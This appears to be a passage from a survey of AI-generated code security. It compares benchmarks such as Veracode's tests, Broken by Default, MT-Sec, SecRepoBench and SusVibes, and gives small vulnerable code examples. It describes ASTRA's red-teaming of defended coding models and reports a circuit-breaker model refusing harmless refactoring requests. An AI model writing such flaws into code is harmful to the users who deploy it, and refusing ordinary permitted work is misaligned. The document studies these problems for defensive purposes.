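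Lyu and colleagues designed their cases to provoke each problem, so the rates don't show how often it occurs in ordinary programming. Their survey suggests that programmers would miss many such suggestions. Of 269 respondents, 81.1% had noticed insecure suggestions, but only 12.3% said they explicitly checked security when reviewing them.

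## Bug type: which flaws models avoid and which they miss

A model's overall vulnerability rate averages over flaws that it handles very differently. It may protect database queries almost every time but hardly ever clean the text it writes to a log. Researchers who compare flaws usually pick a few or sort them into groups first.

### Four classes of bug

Xu and colleagues, who built the red-teaming system ASTRA, group bugs by how the faulty code behaves. In a flow bug, untrusted input reaches a dangerous operation without a check. Their example is a web page that forwards visitors to another address, much like this:

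```python
@app.route("/redirect")
def go():
    address = request.args["url"]
    return redirect(address)
```

Anyone can make a link to this page that ends in the address of a fake login form. A victim who recognises the shop's name at the start of the link may not notice that the page has redirected them to the fake form. SQL injection, path traversal and cross-site scripting are flow bugs too.

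A typestate bug is a wrong order or a missing step in the use of an interface, such as failing to close a file. The function below uses a lock so that the shop saves only one order at a time:

```python
def save_order(order):
    lock.acquire()
    write_to_file(order)
    lock.release()
```

If `write_to_file` fails, the function stops before releasing the lock, and every later order waits forever. A visitor who knows how to cause the failure can stop the shop from taking orders.

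Numeric bugs come from the way computers store numbers. An eight-bit integer can hold only values from −128 to 127, so this line stores 200 as −56:

```python
quantity = np.array([200]).astype(np.int8)
```

A shop that multiplied this quantity by the price would owe its customer money.

Functional bugs are errors specific to a library or service. Amazon's storage service S3 lists at most 1,000 files at a time, and a program has to ask for the rest:

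```python
response = s3.list_objects_v2(Bucket="customer-files")
for item in response["Contents"]:
    check_permissions(item["Key"])
```

This program never checks the permissions of file 1,001.

Some important flaws fit the scheme poorly. Choosing a broken encryption algorithm, for example, involves neither untrusted input nor arithmetic. A missing rule about who may see a picture could count as functional, because that class covers logic errors, but it has little in common with a functional bug such as reading only the first page of a list.

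### Whether one weakness predicts another

ASTRA's search relies on a claim by Xu and colleagues that a model weak on one flaw is probably weak on others of the same class. Their paper supports this only indirectly. In the simulation described earlier, ASTRA found weak points sooner than a search without hierarchies, which would be very unlikely if related requests had nothing in common. But ASTRA used hierarchies for every dimension, so the gain may have come from dimensions other than bug type.

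A direct test would measure many models on several flaws from each class and check whether a model's rate on one flaw predicts its rates on others in that class better than its rates on flaws in other classes. It would also need more than one method of judging the code. Analysers such as CodeGuru trace data to find flow bugs and look for known patterns of misuse to find typestate and functional bugs, and Xu and colleagues chose classes that match these methods. A model could therefore score similarly on two flow bugs because the analyser detects both in the same way.

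No study described here has run such a test, but published results for individual flaws give some idea of whether the classes hold together.

### Veracode's tests of four flaws

The longest series of such results comes from Veracode, a company that sells software security testing. Its *Spring 2026 GenAI Code Security Update* (2026) describes 80 tasks, five for each combination of four languages (Java, JavaScript, C# and Python) and four flaws. In each task, the model completes a function based on a comment describing what the function should do. The function can be written securely or insecurely, and the request doesn't mention security. Veracode's own static analyser then checks the code for the flaw.

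Two of the flaws are SQL injection and cross-site scripting. Another is weak cryptography, which means using an algorithm that attackers can break. The last is log injection, which this line of Python allows:

```python
log.info("Failed login for " + name)
```

A visitor can type a name that contains a line break followed by "Successful login for admin". The log will then record a login that never happened, which could mislead anyone investigating an attack.

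The table gives the share of programs without the targeted flaw. The summer figures are from Veracode's *2026 GenAI Code Security Report* (2026). *AI-written code is getting safer, mostly where it was easy* (Vonk, 2026) lists the October figures.

| | Spring 2026 | Summer 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak cryptography | 86% | 87% | 87% |
| SQL injection | 82% | 83% | 84% |
| Cross-site scripting | 15% | 15% | 18% |
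| Log injection | 13% | 12% | 13% |
| **Reported average** | **55%** | **56%** | **62%** |

These results count against the broad claim that failure on one bug predicts failure on others in the same class. SQL injection, cross-site scripting and log injection are all flow bugs, yet models usually avoid SQL injection and usually fail on the other two. Failure on cross-site scripting is therefore little evidence that a model will write unsafe database queries. A narrower version of the claim could still be true if the models that do best on cross-site scripting also do best on SQL injection, but averages over all models can't show whether they do.

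The programming language also makes a large difference. In spring, 62% of Python programs were secure, compared with 58% in C#, 57% in JavaScript and 29% in Java. By October, Java had reached only 31%, while the other languages ranged from 57% to 64%.

Models that reason before they answer have done better than those that don't, scoring 56% against 51% in the summer report. The gap was larger between two models from the same family that Veracode (2025) tested in October 2025. GPT-5 scored 70% and GPT-5-chat, which doesn't reason first, scored 52%, a difference of about 14 tasks out of 80. But Kabanov's study found that asking for more reasoning didn't improve security in real projects, so the benefit may be limited to short functions. Training models specifically to write code made no clear difference. Veracode's *LLMs Are Getting Smarter, But Not Safer* (2026) gives averages of 51% for coding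 models and 52% for general ones.

### How far current models have improved

Veracode (2026) presented the October average of 62% as the first meaningful gain since 2025. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6-Sol shared first place with 73%, which Veracode called a record, up from 68%. But GPT-5 Mini had scored 72% in Veracode's own October 2025 tests. On 80 tasks, the difference between 72% and 73% is at most two tasks.

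Vonk points out that the set of models grew from 11 to 18, so part of the rise in the average may come from adding stronger models. The results for individual companies are more informative. Claude Opus 4.1 scored 49% in October 2025 and Opus 5.5 scored 73% a year later, which brought Anthropic roughly to the level OpenAI had already reached. OpenAI's best score rose by one point over the same period.

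Vonk also noticed that in October the four flaws averaged 50.4% and the four languages 52.9%, well below the reported average of 62%. Vonk suggests that Veracode may have weighted the categories differently or used different numbers of tasks. But there was a similar mismatch in the summer, when the four flaws averaged 49% and the reported average was 56%, even though Veracode's published design has exactly 20 tasks for each flaw.

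More likely, the breakdowns include many older models. Coding models averaged 51% and general models 52% in the summer report, so together they can't have averaged 56%. Veracode has tested more than 100 models since the series began, and adding a few new ones would barely change an average over all of them.

If so, the breakdown by flaw understates what current models can do. A model that scored 73% wrote about 58 secure programs out of 80. Even if it wrote secure code for all 40 tasks on SQL injection and cryptography, it must also have done so for at least 18 of the 40 tasks on cross-site scripting and log injection. That is 45%, three times the average in the October breakdown. This assumes that the October round used the same 80 tasks and that the score is simply the percentage of programs that were secure.

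The leading models appear to avoid cross-site scripting and log injection nearly half the time without being reminded to, though they still fail on these flaws far more often than on SQL injection. Veracode has argued that current models can't trace data through a program, which would explain their poor results on both flaws, but the best scores are too high for this to be an absolute limit.

### Five categories in *Broken by Default*

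Veracode's tasks include no numeric bugs. Blain and Noiseux cover them in *Broken by Default*, which combines formal verification with a search for known patterns. They gave seven models 500 ordinary requests, 100 in each of five categories, and checked the 3,500 resulting programs:

| Category | What the programs did | Vulnerable |
|---|---|---|
| Integer arithmetic | Calculated with whole numbers and converted them between types | 87% |
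| Memory allocation | Reserved and used memory in C and C++ | 67% |
| Input handling | Built database queries, file paths and system commands | 56% |
| Authentication | Stored passwords, created login tokens | 44% |
| Cryptography | Generated keys, chose encryption methods | 25% |

Overall, 55.8% of programs were vulnerable, ranging from 48.4% for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 62.4% for GPT-4o.

Integer arithmetic and memory allocation have the highest failure rates, and many of the failures in both categories come from the same mistake, the unchecked multiplication of `n` shown in the earlier `malloc` example. Because of this overlap, the high rates are some evidence, but limited, that models are weak on numeric bugs in general.

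The 87% rate also depends on how flaws are detected, because formal verification can report overflows that would never happen in practice. The verification software proved a flaw in only 1,055 of the roughly 1,950 programs counted as vulnerable, and the rest matched a suspicious pattern. Blain and Noiseux tried to trigger the flaw in seven selected programs and succeeded with six. Four of the seven came from memory allocation, two from input handling, one from authentication and none from integer arithmetic. Blain and Noiseux founded the company that makes the verification software, so they have an interest in showing that it finds what other tools miss.

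The models are also old or small by current standards. They include GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, Llama 3.3 and Claude Haiku 4.5, but not the strongest models available at the time of the study.

The age of the models probably matters most for memory flaws. In a smaller test with 50 requests, Blain and Noiseux told five models to follow security best practice and guard against integer overflow, but the vulnerability rate fell only from 64.8% to 60.8%. Authentication and cryptography improved a little. Memory allocation hardly changed, even though integer overflow caused many of its flaws and the models had been told to guard against it. Newer models respond better. In the C and C++ projects that Sun and colleagues used, a general reminder raised the share of GPT-5.6 Sol's code that was both correct and secure from 42% to 68% when the surrounding code was insecure.

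### Access control in whole applications

Both Veracode and *Broken by Default* test short pieces of code for flaws that an analyser can recognise. Neither tests access control, which is whether an application lets the right people see the right data. The main part of access control is authorization, which determines what each user may do after logging in.

Duarte, Oke and Melo (2026), in *ABSENTIA*, give the example of a web page that returns an invoice without checking whose it is. In Python it might look like this:

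```python
@app.route("/invoices/<int:number>")
@login_required
def show_invoice(number):
    return database.get_invoice(number)
```

A customer can read another customer's invoice by changing the number in the page's address, even though the page requires a login, accepts only whole numbers, and can use a safe database query. Duarte and colleagues explain that injection is a flow of data, whereas authorization is a relation between people and the things they may act on. An analyser that traces data does not detect this flaw, because the number never becomes part of a command.

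The best-known figure on such flaws, cited in a survey by Jha and colleagues, comes from *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications* (Deng, Fan and Meng, 2026), an audit of 200 applications that people had built mainly by describing them to an AI tool and had then put online. Deng and colleagues found 1,186 vulnerabilities, about six per application, and 91% of the applications had at least one. They rated about 66% of the vulnerabilities as high or critical in severity, and most of these involved access control, injection or authentication.

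The audit is valuable because it covers software in actual use, which benchmarks don't. But the 91% mostly reflects how many chances there are for a mistake in a whole application. At the 20% error rate in the earlier web application example, 11 chances would be enough to reach 91%. Access control may also be prominent because almost every page that shows private data needs it. A model could make more access-control mistakes than cryptographic ones just because an application checks permissions in fifty places and encrypts data in one. An audit would have to count correct checks as well as missing ones to show which flaw models handle worse.

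By contrast, SecurityWeek reports that the security company Xint examined similar applications and found that injection "barely showed up". Flaws that let a user open someone else's record by changing its number, as in the invoice example, were far less common than Xint had expected. Xint concluded that the AI companies had made real progress on these flaws. Invicti, another security company, studied more than 20,000 generated applications for *Security issues in vibe-coded web applications* (2025). It also found that security was improving overall, although several kinds of weakness remained very common.

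The two accounts may be compatible, because flaws can be rarer than a researcher expected and still be among the most common in a large sample. The applications may also have come from different tools and dates. Invicti generated its own applications, while Deng and colleagues studied ones that other people had built and published, and may have changed many times since the first request.

Missing access control is hard to detect, so any count of these flaws is uncertain. Duarte and colleagues built a system that directs AI agents to search an application systematically for them. They tested it on 30 known flaws from 25 projects. It flagged 19, but it also flagged the repaired version of two of these, which leaves 17. Another model checked everything the system had reported and confirmed 51%. An audit that relied on such a tool could miss many real flaws and report many false ones.

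### Why some flaws are easier to avoid

Veracode explains its results by whether a model can spot a flaw from a local pattern or needs to know where the data came from. A model can recognise an unsafe database query from a single line, but to prevent cross-site scripting or log injection, it may have to follow a visitor's text through several functions. According to Vonk, Veracode's co-founder Chris Wysopal has made a similar argument, and doesn't think models' improvement on cross-site scripting yet proves that they have learned to follow data.

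SQL injection fits this explanation well. The standard safe query sends the visitor's text to the database separately:

```python
db.execute("SELECT * FROM users WHERE name = ?", (name,))
```

This is safe whoever supplied `name`, so the model doesn't need to know. It is also no harder to write than the unsafe version.

Log injection fits this explanation less well. A model could remove line breaks from every value just before logging it, again without knowing the source. This would take one short line that an ordinary user would never notice. Knowing the source only helps the model decide whether that line is necessary. The difficulty may therefore lie less in following data than in adding a step the program doesn't need in order to work.

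That would also explain the numeric bugs. The check that prevents an overflow in `malloc` is a single comparison that doesn't depend on who chose `n`, yet the models in *Broken by Default* usually left it out. Safe database queries and modern encryption methods replace unsafe code rather than add to it. Models did comparatively well on cryptography in both studies, and on SQL injection in Veracode's.

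Several results don't fit this pattern. A password-hashing function designed to resist guessing takes about as much code as a fast one that attackers can defeat, but 44% of the authentication programs in *Broken by Default* were vulnerable. In JavaScript, a standard defence against cross-site scripting is to assign text to `textContent`, which displays it as text, instead of `innerHTML`, which treats it as HTML. Either assignment takes one line. If a safe alternative of equal length were enough, models should do far better on cross-site scripting than 15% to 18%.

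Java is another exception. It has had a standard way to separate text from database commands for decades, but Veracode found that many models did much worse in Java even on SQL injection. Veracode suspects that the models learned from large amounts of old Java code written before safer methods became common. A safe method helps only if a model uses it by default, and whether it does can vary by language.

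Access control differs from all of these because no standard method can determine who should have access to what. The invoice page may need to compare the invoice's owner with the person who has logged in, but an accountant may need to see every invoice, and a manager only those of one department. Unless the rule is in the request or the existing code, the model has to guess it. *Repairing Broken Access Control in Web Applications with LLMs* (2026) tested models on 46 real flaws of this kind and found that the models failed most often because they did not work out the intended rule. They were repairing applications that already had users and roles, and a request for a new application often gives the model less information.

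Lack of information is only one cause. Deng and colleagues traced the vulnerabilities in their audit to three kinds of problem: the agent never recognised a security requirement, forgot it, or gave it less priority than getting a feature to work. Only the first could come from not knowing the rule or the flaw. Results from SusVibes, the benchmark of feature requests for existing projects, also suggest that knowing the type of flaw isn't enough. Zhao reports that hints about the relevant CWE raised security by only about 3 percentage points, while the share of working solutions fell by up to 7.

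### Whether the rankings agree

If some flaws were inherently harder for models, different studies should rank them in a similar order. The table compares the vulnerability rates for three flaws, using the early study of Copilot by Pearce and colleagues, *Broken by Default*, and Veracode's October figures:

| | SQL injection | Cross-site scripting | Weak cryptography |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot, 2021 | 58% | 19% | – |
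| Blain and Noiseux, April 2026 | 56%, with file paths and system commands | – | 25% |
| Veracode, October 2026 | 16% | 82% | 13% |

Copilot's code was three times as likely to be vulnerable to SQL injection as to cross-site scripting, but in Veracode's tests cross-site scripting was five times as common as SQL injection. Differences in the tasks or the judges probably account for much of this reversal. Models may well have learned to write safer database queries since 2021, but it is hard to believe they became four times worse at cross-site scripting while improving at nearly everything else. The choice of task could matter because many web frameworks automatically make text harmless when they insert it into a page template. Tasks that ask for a function to build the page as a string would therefore produce many more flaws than tasks that use such a template.

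Copilot's path traversal results showed that tasks for the same flaw can differ as much as tasks for different flaws. That study had only three tasks per flaw, so a different choice of tasks could easily change the ranking of flaws. Veracode used 20 tasks per flaw and *Broken by Default* used 100 per category, which is much better, but each study relied on an analyser made by the company that ran it.

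The ranking of models also changes between studies. In Veracode's October 2025 tests, GPT-5 scored 70% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 50%. On the web servers of BaxBench, with a general security reminder, von Arx and colleagues found that GPT-5 scored 52% and Sonnet 4.5 scored 70%. BaxBench also requires the program to work and attacks it in several ways, so a model can do well on one test and poorly on the other, and its score can't be carried over to other tasks. GPT-5.5 led Veracode's summer results with 68%, but Lagonsin reports that it and three other recent models gave working answers without the targeted flaw only 24% to 36% of the time.

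Cryptography comes closest to a consistent result, with the lowest vulnerability rate in both 2026 studies in the table. But Zed's autocomplete model Zeta still chose a weak cryptographic method 90% of the time when the surrounding code gave no hint. Zhao found that the models and agents tested on SusVibes were careful about different categories of flaw, so a single ranking of flaws by difficulty may not hold for all of them. This is a reason for red teams to test each model separately, with several tasks for every flaw, before concentrating on the types where it seems weakest.

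## Task type: writing, completing and changing code

Programmers ask models to write new code and to finish, extend or reorganise existing code. A model that avoids a flaw when writing a new function may leave or add the same flaw when changing an old one. Xu and colleagues therefore made task type one of ASTRA's dimensions.

### What the model sees and controls

Xu and colleagues give an example much like this function, which saves a file that a visitor uploads to a website:

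```python
def save_upload(file):
    name = file.filename
    if "/" in name:
        return "Invalid name"
    with open("uploads/" + name, "wb") as f:
        f.write(file.read())
```

On a Linux server, the check keeps the file inside the `uploads` folder but doesn't restrict the file type. If the server runs scripts from that folder, a visitor can upload a script and make the server run it by opening its address.

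In a generation task, the model is given only a description, such as a request for a function that saves visitors' files. It controls the whole design, so it could make the function accept only pictures or replace each visitor's file name with a new one. There is no existing code to lead the model towards a mistake, but the prompt also doesn't point out the danger.

In a completion task, the programmer may have written the code up to and including the check, leaving the model to save the file. The supplied code shows that the file name comes from an upload, which a description might not. But the check looks like a complete defence, and the most obvious next lines save the file without another check.

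An editing task might be to add a small preview of each picture. The model is given the whole function, but the request focuses on the preview, and a programmer may prefer a change that leaves unrelated lines alone. The new code can also need its own defences, for example against a small file that expands into an enormous picture.

A faithful refactoring keeps the flaw, because rejecting scripts would change what the function does. A careless refactoring can also add a new one. If the model puts the name check and the saving in separate functions, a programmer may later call the saving function directly and skip the check.

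A judge that examines only the finished program doesn't separate flaws that the model introduced from flaws that the programmer supplied.

### Three defences and three task types

Xu and colleagues measured ASTRA's attack success rate by task type on three of their own defended models. Each defence works differently.

A guard model is a separate model that reads the request and the answer and blocks either if it looks unsafe. It does not change how the coding model writes code.

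Circuit breakers alter the coding model's own weights through further training on safe and unsafe examples, so that requests resembling the unsafe ones produce garbled text. Xu and colleagues count garbled text as a refusal.

Deliberative alignment trains a model to reason through written safety rules before answering. A model trained this way can respond to a risky coding request by writing a safer program.

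| | Guard model | Circuit breakers | Deliberative alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Requests refused** | | | |
| Likely to lead to vulnerable code | 61% | 68% | 2% |
| Harmless | 46% | 58% | 0% |
| **Attack success by task type** | | | |
| Completion | 15% | 37% | 13% |
| Refactoring | 44% | 4% | 16% |
| Generation | 15% | 30% | 17% |
| **Attack success by program complexity** | | | |
| Simple | 14% | – | 16% |
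| Medium | 37% | – | 16% |
| Complex | 41% | – | 20% |

The model with circuit breakers had an attack success rate of only 4% on refactoring tasks because, as Xu and colleagues explain, it refused most refactoring requests. They suggest that the harmless examples included too few refactoring tasks.

The table puts a rough upper limit on how many refactoring requests the model answered. If ASTRA sent 100 requests of each type and the 68% refusal rate covers all 300, the model answered 96. At least 37 of these answers were completions and at least 30 were generated programs, because that many were vulnerable, so the model answered at most 29 refactoring requests. If it answered only ten, the four vulnerable programs would be 40% of its refactoring answers.

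This model refused one harmless request, and the words that most influenced the refusal included "CSV", "conversion" and "utility", which suggests that the distinction was crude. Xu and colleagues conclude that the training taught the model to recognise risky kinds of task rather than to write secure code.

The guard model had the opposite problem. Refactoring attacks succeeded 44% of the time, three times as often as attacks using the other two tasks. Xu and colleagues attribute this to the code that users supply for refactoring, which may differ from the guard's training data. Since a guard only blocks or allows answers, the coding model may have written vulnerable code equally often in all three tasks. Testing the same model without the guard would show whether it did.

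The deliberative alignment results best show how secure the code itself was, because the model hardly ever refused. The rates were close, at 13%, 16% and 17%. Xu and colleagues don't give the number of requests behind them, but even with 200 of each type, a gap of four points could easily be chance. They also don't specify which judge scored these answers, and their small judge model was unreliable on code from this defence. The results therefore offer little evidence that task type affected how secure the model's code was.

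More complex programs made attacks more successful, especially against the guard. Elsewhere in the paper, Xu and colleagues say that complex language features reduced the share of secure code by 4–21%. The 4% matches the four-point change for deliberative alignment. With the guard, however, the share of secure code fell from 86% to 59%, which is a drop of 27 points, or 31% in relative terms. Neither figure matches the 21%, which may come from a different calculation or set of requests.

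Complexity might also explain part of the difference between task types. A refactoring request must include a program, and that program may be more complex than anything a short description calls for. The table doesn't separately show attack success for simple and complex refactoring.

### Building a program over several requests

MT-Sec, a benchmark that Rawal and colleagues published in October 2025, comes closer to a controlled comparison. They took 792 single requests from two earlier benchmarks, SecCodePLT and BaxBench, and had GPT-4o turn each into three conversations of three requests, making 2,376 conversations in total. Three security experts reviewed the conversations, and the researchers rewrote those that failed.

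The conversations develop programs in three ways. Expansion adds functions step by step, editing revises earlier code, and refactoring reorganises it. For example, one original request is for a function that runs whatever system command the user names. In the expansion version, the function first runs commands without arguments, then with one, then with any number. In the editing version, the user requests a fixed command in the first two turns, then says in the third that they have changed their mind and want to choose the command. In the refactoring version, the model later splits its code into smaller functions.

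Every conversation ends with the same goal as the original request, so the researchers could reuse the original functional and security tests. They tested 32 models. Claude Opus 4 had the highest average correct-and-secure rate across the conversations, with these results:

| | Correct and secure | Correct but insecure | Insecure share of correct programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single request | 51.9% | 12.7% | 20% |
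| Expansion | 30.8% | 14.7% | 32% |
| Editing | 41.7% | 13.5% | 24% |
| Refactoring | 47.7% | 11.1% | 19% |

The last column, calculated from the other two, separates lost security from lost correctness. After expansion, the correct-and-secure rate was 21 points lower than for a single request. If the insecure share of correct programs had stayed at 20%, the rate would still have fallen by about 15 points, because fewer programs worked. The other 6 points were lost because the insecure share rose. Lost correctness also accounts for about three quarters of the fall after editing. After refactoring, fewer programs worked, but those that did were about as secure as before.

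GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3 show the same pattern. The insecure share was 17% to 20% for single requests, 25% to 33% after expansion, 24% to 27% after editing, and 19% to 20% after refactoring.

However, the programs that worked after expansion may come from different tasks than those that worked after a single request. If expansion mostly broke programs that would have been secure, the insecure share of working programs would rise even if the model handled security as well as before. Comparing only the tasks that the model solved both ways would avoid this problem. *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* compares models in a similar way, counting only the tasks that all of them solved.

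The refactoring result is compatible with ASTRA's 44% for the guard model. In MT-Sec, the first request already describes the main function and the model then reorganises its own code, whereas in ASTRA the user supplies the code. MT-Sec therefore suggests that models rarely add flaws when they reorganise their own programs, but it doesn't test how they handle flaws in code written by someone else.

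### Why conversations made the code worse

To test whether conversation length explains the lower scores, Rawal and colleagues placed two unrelated requests before the real one. On the tasks from SecCodePLT, o4-mini's correct-and-secure rate was 56.8% for a single request, 58% with the unrelated requests added, and 38.7% after expansion.

They also combined the three expansion requests into one long request:

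| Correct and secure | o4-mini | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original single request | 56.8% | 53.5% | 52.5% |
| Three requests combined into one | 51.8% | 49.8% | 49.6% |
| Three separate requests | 38.7% | 38.9% | 36.4% |

The extra instructions lowered the score by 3 to 5 points, and splitting them into separate requests lowered it by another 11 to 13. The content was the same in the last two rows, so how the model received it seems to matter.

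Part of this drop could come from the scoring, though. For expansion, the researchers joined the code from all three answers before testing it, since a model might build the program in pieces. Leftover code from an early answer could break a program whose final version would have worked. The single long request produced only one answer, so it didn't have this problem.

Two examples show how security can also suffer. In one, Qwen3 8B had to write a function that signs messages. When a single request asked for a function that lets the user choose the algorithm, the model's code rejected insecure algorithms, as the request required. In the editing version, the first two requests used a fixed, secure algorithm, so the code needed no check. The third let the user choose, which made a check necessary, but the edited code accepted insecure algorithms even though the request repeated the rule against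 them.

In the other example, o3 built a message log for a chat room. When given the whole task at once, it limited both the number and the size of messages. When the task grew over three requests, it limited only the number, so an attacker could still send enormous messages.

Adding security advice that described the relevant risk to the last request raised o4-mini's correct-and-secure rate after expansion from 30.6% to 35.5%. Repeating the advice in every request raised it only to 32.3%, and in one case led the model to rewrite a correct check and break it. All three rates were well below the 49.4% that o4-mini achieved on single requests without advice.

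In conversations, models also refused some requests that they had answered when given them alone. Claude Sonnet 4 had the highest refusal rate, at 2.7%, which is too low to explain much of the drop.

### Full programs and code diffs

Many programming tools have the model return a code diff, which lists only the lines to remove and add, instead of rewriting the whole file for every change. Rawal and colleagues compared the two formats on editing conversations. The model always wrote a full program first. For the next two requests, it returned either a full program or a diff, which the researchers applied to the existing code.

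| | Correct and secure, full programs | Correct and secure, diffs | Insecure share of correct, full programs | Insecure share of correct, diffs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 46.9% | 44.6% | 23% | 26% |
| o4-mini | 48.1% | 37.7% | 23% | 34% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 39.4% | 29.7% | 33% | 43% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 41.5% | 30.5% | 31% | 41% |
| GPT-4o | 40.1% | 29.1% | 29% | 40% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 32B | 42.9% | 22.6% | 25% | 40% |

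All six models did worse when writing diffs than when writing whole programs, and a larger share of their working programs was insecure. This is stronger evidence than most comparisons of task type, because the requested changes and the tests were the same. Writing a whole program may give a model a chance to revise every line, whereas a diff encourages it to focus only on the part that has to change.

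But results with Aider, a tool that turns a model into a coding agent, suggest that diffs don't have to be less secure. After o4-mini edited code in Aider, 27% of its correct programs were insecure with diffs and 26% with whole files. For o3, the figures were 24% and 22%. Aider checks the edited code for errors and lets the model try again if an edit doesn't fit the file. This could have made diffs easier for the model, although Aider also changes the model's instructions.

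Some models often fail to produce usable diffs. Gemini 2.5 Flash often used up its three attempts without producing a diff that Aider could apply. Its correct-and-secure rate after expansion was 7.0% with diffs and 31.7% with whole files. A low score for editing may therefore reflect difficulty with the diff format more than a tendency to write insecure code.

### Generation and completion in earlier benchmarks

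CyberSecEval, which Meta released in 2023, was an early benchmark with both generation and completion tasks. It was built from insecure lines found in public code. In the completion tasks, the model received the ten lines before the insecure one. In the generation tasks, it received a written instruction that a language model had produced from the insecure line and the code around it. The same analyser judged the answers to both.

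This design covers the same insecure practices in both tasks but changes the hints the model receives. Completion prompts kept the original comments, including the remarks about insecure practices that Apart Research later removed. An instruction written from the insecure code might omit such a hint or turn it into an explicit requirement. Either change could cause a difference between the two scores.

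SecCodePLT, a newer benchmark, runs much of the code it tests instead of relying on an analyser. Rawal and colleagues took tasks from it in which the model writes a function from a description. The benchmark also has tasks in which the model completes code in real C and C++ projects.

These two sets differ in programming language, likely flaws and tests as well as in task, so comparing them would not isolate the effect of the task. *SecRepoBench* (Shen, Dilgren and colleagues, 2025) reports that the C and C++ tasks measure correctness with inputs from a fuzzer, a program that feeds software unusual data to try to make it crash. Such inputs can show that code doesn't crash on unusual data, but they are a poor test of whether it gives the right answer.

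### Completing code in real C and C++ projects

SecRepoBench has 318 completion tasks from 27 C and C++ projects. Each task is based on a real flaw that a fuzzer found. Shen and colleagues removed the part of a function that the developers had changed to fix the flaw, and replaced it with a neutral description. The benchmark checks correctness with tests that the projects' developers wrote.

If the fix only added a safety check, they also removed some of the surrounding code. Otherwise the gap would have revealed the exact size and position of the missing check. They renamed a variable in each function to make it harder for a model to reproduce code it remembered from training.

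The researchers tested 29 models alone and 15 combinations of a model and an agent. A model working alone received the unfinished function and the five functions that a search ranked as most relevant. An agent could explore the whole project.

| | Correct, alone | Correct, agent | Correct and secure, alone | Correct and secure, agent | Insecure share of correct, alone | Insecure share of correct, agent |
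|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.1% | 79.6% | 39.3% | 51.3% | 27% | 36% |
| o3 | 47.5% | 76.4% | 32.4% | 53.5% | 32% | 30% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 52.2% | 73.9% | 31.1% | 43.7% | 40% | 41% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 48.1% | 69.5% | 27.4% | 47.5% | 43% | 32% |

The agent in this table is OpenHands. Shen and colleagues conclude that agents mainly made code more correct, with a smaller gain in security. Their separate security score counts any code that survives the attack as secure, even if it does the wrong thing. Access to the whole project helped agents finish the task, but the insecure share of working programs fell only slightly on average, from 36% for the models alone to 33% across the 15 agent combinations.

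When code from the best combination, OpenHands with o3, worked but didn't withstand the attack, the most common reason was a missing check. In one task, from the spelling checker Hunspell, the developers' version confirmed that a position lay within a word before reading the letter there. The agent omitted this check, although it could read the code that calculated the position. The second most common reason was an incorrect check. In 8.5% of tasks, the agent's code didn't compile, often because it referred to a variable or function that didn't exist.

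### Adding features to real projects

SusVibes tests larger changes. To make each task, its developers took a version of a project from before a security fix, deleted the insecure feature, and had an agent write a request for it. The reference solutions average 175 lines, and the projects average 236,000. The model has to work out where the feature belongs and which existing code to use.

One task asks for a function in the web framework Django that checks a password. The secure version does extra work when an account has no usable password, so that every check takes about the same time. Claude Sonnet 4, working in the agent SWE-agent, wrote a version that returned immediately in that case. It gave the correct result and passed the functional tests, but an attacker could use the difference in timing to learn which usernames exist.

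The original results are now old. The security company Endor Labs keeps testing new agents on a 200-task version of the benchmark. The table combines results from Endor Labs' *AI Coding Agent Security Benchmark* with those that Compagna (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra on Codex*, reported in September:

| Agent and model | Correct | Correct and secure | Insecure share of correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-agent, Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.3% | 7.8% | 86% |
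| Cursor, GPT-5.5 | 84.9% | 24.0% | 72% |
| Codex, GPT-5.6 Sol | 67.6% | 20.1% | 70% |
| Claude Code, Claude Opus 5 | 73.7% | 32.4% | 56% |
| Codex, GPT-6 Astra | 82.1% | 34.1% | 58% |
| Claude Code, Claude Fable 5.1 | 87.2% | 36.9% | 58% |

The newest models in the table write more working code, and a smaller share of it is insecure. Still, more than half of their working solutions failed the security tests, even though Endor Labs asks agents to follow security best practice. Endor Labs sells a security tool for coding agents, so it has a commercial interest in this finding.

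The scores exclude solutions that Endor Labs believes the agent remembered from training or copied. This changes some models' scores considerably. *Fable 5.1 takes the top spot* (Compagna, 2026) gives Opus 5 a correct-and-secure rate of 46.4% with those solutions and 32.4% without them. All benchmarks based on public projects have this problem, but a model has less to remember when it is asked for an entirely new program.

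The agent software also affects the score. *Claude Fable 5, take two* (Compagna, 2026) reports a correct-and-secure rate of 29% for Fable 5 in Cursor. The same model scored 19.6% in Claude Code. A similar difference between two benchmarks could therefore come from the agent software instead of the task.

An existing project can also help a model avoid a flaw. One task was to build a page that displays the error log of Home Assistant, a program for controlling household devices. The project had a simple way to publish a file, but using it would have bypassed the login check and let anyone on the network read the log. Before writing anything, Fable 5.1 read the code that publishes files and identified this problem, which a description of the page alone would not have revealed. It then built a page that requires a login. According to Compagna, no other agent in the tests solved this task securely.

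*SecureVibeBench* (2025) gives an agent the same task a human developer was doing when they first introduced a vulnerability into a C or C++ project. It checks for new flaws as well as the original one, whereas SecRepoBench and SusVibes test mainly for the known flaw. According to Papernotes' summary of the paper, SWE-agent with Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the highest rate of correct and secure solutions, at 23.8%. This is lower than the rates of about 50% in SecRepoBench, possibly in part because new flaws can also count against an agent in SecureVibeBench.

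### Whether task type matters by itself

More than half of the best agents' working solutions were insecure in Endor Labs' tests on SusVibes, where agents add features, compared with about a third in SecRepoBench, where they complete functions. Task type may not explain the whole gap, because SusVibes uses Python and covers dozens of kinds of flaw, while SecRepoBench uses C and C++ and covers mainly memory errors. The changes in SusVibes are also larger, which creates more chances for a mistake.

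Comparing generation with completion has the same problem. Shen and colleagues report that GPT-5 wrote correct and secure code for 53.8% of BaxBench's web servers but only 39.3% of SecRepoBench's completions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o3-mini scored higher than GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 on BaxBench but lower on SecRepoBench. This change in order suggests that the two benchmarks test partly different abilities, because if completion were only harder, every model's score should fall but their order should stay roughly the same. The difference might involve the task, the language or the type of flaw.

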